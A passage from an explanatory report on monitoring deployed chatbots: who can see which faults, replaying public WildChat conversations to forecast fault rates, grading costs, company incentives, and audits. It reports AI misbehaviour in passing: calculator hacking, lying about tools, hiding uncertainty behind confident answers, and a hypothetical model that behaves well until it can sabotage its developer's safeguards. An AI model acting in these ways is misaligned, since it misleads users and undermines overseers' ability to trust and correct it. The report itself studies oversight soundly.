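Suppose the chatbot company also sells access to its model, and a pharmacy chain builds its own assistant on it. A customer who takes warfarin asks the assistant about back pain, follows its advice to take ibuprofen, and starts to bleed. The customer knows about the bleeding but may not connect it with the advice. The pharmacy chain has the conversation but not the model's reasoning. The chatbot company may keep the request in its logs for 30 days, or may not keep it at all if the chain has arranged for that. The regulator doesn't learn of the case until somebody reports it.

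| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Conversations in its own products; the chain of thought; training data | How other firms use the model, unless they tell it; what happens to users afterwards |
| Firm building on the model | Its own users' conversations and complaints; its system prompt and tools | The full chain of thought; training data; faults that other firms have found |
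| User | Their own conversation and what happened next | How often other people receive the same fault |
| Regulator | Published documents, incident reports and information it has the power to demand | Conversations and faults that nobody reports |

Workshop participants called this problem "information asymmetry in monitoring". Employers face a similar problem, because staff may use AI services through personal accounts that the employer can't see. Contracts and privacy law can make these gaps harder to close. According to a paper cited by Rao and colleagues, activity logs may contain personal data that firms can't legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. OpenAI makes customers who choose zero retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. Zero retention protects confidentiality, but this arrangement moves part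 of the monitoring to firms that may have less experience of it.

The pharmacy chain can give the developer useful information without sharing conversations. It could report that 6 in 100 answers lacked a warning, and include an invented conversation that produces the same fault, so that the developer could reproduce the problem without learning anything about a customer.

Central measurement fails almost completely for open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own computer and train it further, and the developer receives no logs. One participant described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Companies that host open-weight models can measure traffic on their own servers, but people who want to misuse a model have good reason to run it elsewhere.

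Open weights make testing easier because outsiders can read the model's chain of thought, examine its internal activity and estimate rare failures with methods that require access to the parameters. They can learn a great deal about how the model responds to a given message, but nobody knows how often people send that message.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders who can't obtain private logs can replay conversations that people have agreed to publish. The best-tested source is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and explicitly agreed to the collection and release of their anonymised chats.

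Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting rates differed from those in real use by a mean multiplicative error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent private conversations. Picking the better of two models from the WildChat results was correct 63.9 per cent of the time, while guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

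This is a respectable result for old and often trivial data. Sheahan and Carroll report that about 67 per cent of the sampled conversations had no more than two user turns and 3 per cent were just a single greeting. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the actual rate. But the method picks the wrong model more than a third of the time, so it is better suited to deciding what to investigate than to judging which model is safer.

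WildChat was much less useful for faults in agents' work, such as lying about tools, because its short chats from 2023 contain few of the long tasks and tools that people now give to models. Sheahan and Carroll, who also included two older models, found that errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. They must have averaged these errors differently from those behind the 2.44× figure, which would otherwise be higher.

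Outsiders also lose evidence because companies rarely let them read the full chain of thought. This doesn't affect the grading of disallowed content, because OpenAI's graders judge it without seeing the reasoning. For misalignment, Williams and colleagues found that the mean error on WildChat rose from 2.5× to 3.1× when the grader could not see the reasoning. The difference could be due to chance, but the comparison covered so few categories that it could easily have missed a real loss. The loss was larger for concealed uncertainty, where only the reasoning shows that the model was guessing when it gave a confident answer. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error there roughly tripled without the reasoning.

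Unless the developer gives them early access, outsiders also can't test a model until its release, which is too late for their forecast to influence the decision to release it.

Anyone can use public data to compare models from different companies, which is an advantage over private logs. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios. The two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 possible pairs. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the order, but that doesn't rule out bias, since both judges are OpenAI's. The agreement with Anthropic's tool is some reassurance.

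Without releasing any conversations, other developers could make WildChat more informative by repeating OpenAI's comparison and publishing how far forecasts from WildChat are from their own real rates. Until they publish this, an outsider who replays WildChat with another company's model can't tell whether to expect an error of 2× or 20×.

### The cost of a million conversations

Suppose the chatbot company replays a million conversations and grades the new replies for 20 faults. Prices vary between models and change often, so this example assumes round figures of $2 per million tokens a model reads and $10 per million it writes. Specialists, such as pharmacists, cost $90 an hour and take five minutes to check an answer.

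| Step | Unit cost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each reply | $0.014 | $14,000 |
| Grader reads 3,000 tokens and writes 400 for each reply, once for each of 20 faults | $0.01 per grading | $200,000 |
| Specialists check 200 flagged replies for each fault | $7.50 per check | $30,000 |
| Total | | $244,000 |

Most of the money is spent on reading each reply 20 times, once for each fault. A single grader that looked for all 20 faults and wrote 2,000 tokens would cost $26,000 instead of $200,000, but it might miss more faults. The company could compare the two approaches on a few thousand replies before choosing. Having specialists read every reply would cost $7.5 million.

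The number of conversations a company has to grade depends on how rare a fault it wants to rule out, and hardly at all on how many users it has. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 answers without the fault. The replay costs $244,000, which is a quarter of a cent per user for a service with 100 million users and about $24 per user for one with 10,000. The smaller service may also have too few conversations. Requiring the same precision from every company would therefore favour large ones, unless small ones could share graders or rely on the developer's tests for faults that don't depend on their own product.

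Agents cost more to monitor because their tasks are longer. OpenAI's estimate of 20 per cent extra computing power is one of the few published figures. Workshop participants also said it was difficult to hire qualified staff and get permission for research. One complained that an organisation can take months to approve a study with human participants, even one exempt from full ethical review.

### Reasons not to look

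The rule that a check is worth making if *p* × *h* > *c* counts all the harm that acting on a finding would avoid, whoever would suffer it. A company that bears only a tenth of that harm, through lost customers and lawsuits, has a reason to make the check only if

*p* × *h*/10 > *c*.

The $300 daily check that was worthwhile above $300,000 of avoided harm would then benefit the company only above $3 million.

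Careful measurement can also make a company look worse than its competitors. Suppose two companies' chatbots each give 10 faulty answers in every 100,000. The more careful company's grader catches 90 per cent of them and the other's catches 20 per cent, so the first company reports a rate of 9 per 100,000 and the second reports 2. A company that knows about faults may also have to report them, or explain in court why it didn't fix them.

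Participants in the NIST workshops similarly saw few incentives to report incidents, and one said that companies need customers who are willing to pay for monitoring as an extra feature. Papers in the review also cited fear of legal exposure and the protection of trade secrets as reasons to withhold information. These are opinions and arguments, and they don't measure how much companies withhold. Publicity was selective in at least one case, when OpenAI's announcement of its replay study left out the unfavourable overall comparison. The company did publish that comparison in the paper, along with its worst errors, so concern for reputation doesn't always stop companies from disclosing unfavourable results.

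### Checking a company's figures

Self-reporting is fast and cheap, and it uses data that nobody else has. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan argues that developers who publish descriptions of how their models should behave should also report how closely the models follow them. Such reports give the public something specific to hold a company to. But the company chooses the categories, the sample and the grader, and it can leave out embarrassing figures. An outsider who reads that a chatbot's fault rate is 2 per 100,000 can't tell whether faults are rare or the grader misses many of them.

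An auditor with secure access could find out by drawing a fresh sample and reading the chain of thought on the company's own computers, then taking away only totals. The auditor could also plant answers with known faults to see how many the grader caught. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* makes the broader case that independent evaluations can give a fuller picture of a system's abilities, safeguards and risks than developers may obtain themselves.

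Auditors would read conversations that users thought were confidential, but this privacy concern is more a reason to control access strictly than to refuse it. OpenAI already allows a limited number of staff and contractors to read conversations for certain purposes, and it logs their access. Auditors' independence is harder to secure, because they rely on the company to disclose which logs exist and may hesitate to criticise a client that could hire someone else. One workshop participant also noted that outside evaluations are often one-off events, which makes them poorly suited to tracking a system that changes every month.

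Published forecasts test whether a company understands its own model. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes that a regulator could describe new tests to a developer, ask it to predict the results without running them, and score its predictions. If the developer did little better than chance, the regulator could demand more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release. Deployment simulation applies a similar idea to real use, which removes one way to cheat because a company can't run next month's conversations before they happen.

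A forecast can still look accurate when the true rate is much higher, because a grader that misses most faults lowers both the forecast and the measured rate. A company can also score well by predicting no change, so the regulator has to compare the company's forecasts with that baseline. Chan points out that punishing underestimates more heavily than overestimates would encourage developers to exaggerate, and suggests also judging their reasoning or penalising those who consistently overestimate. A company may also never check its forecasts, as when OpenAI changed its simulation and left its GPT-5.5 forecasts unchecked.

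Combining forecasts with an audit would deal with most of these problems. Before release, the company would give the auditor its forecasts, graders and sampling rules. After release, the auditor would measure the outcome, test the graders with planted faults and publish the result, even if the company had since changed its software. The auditor could also grade some of the excluded conversations where users and customers allowed it.

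*Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* argues that being able to predict how a model generalises on some tasks may not carry over to the cases that matter most, such as a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to turn against its developers. Testers may be unable to create that opportunity, and it may never arise in ordinary conversations. If a company has a good forecasting record, a regulator could reasonably trust its forecast of how often its chatbot will omit a warning about medicines, but still require separate evidence that the model won't sabotage the company's safeguards.
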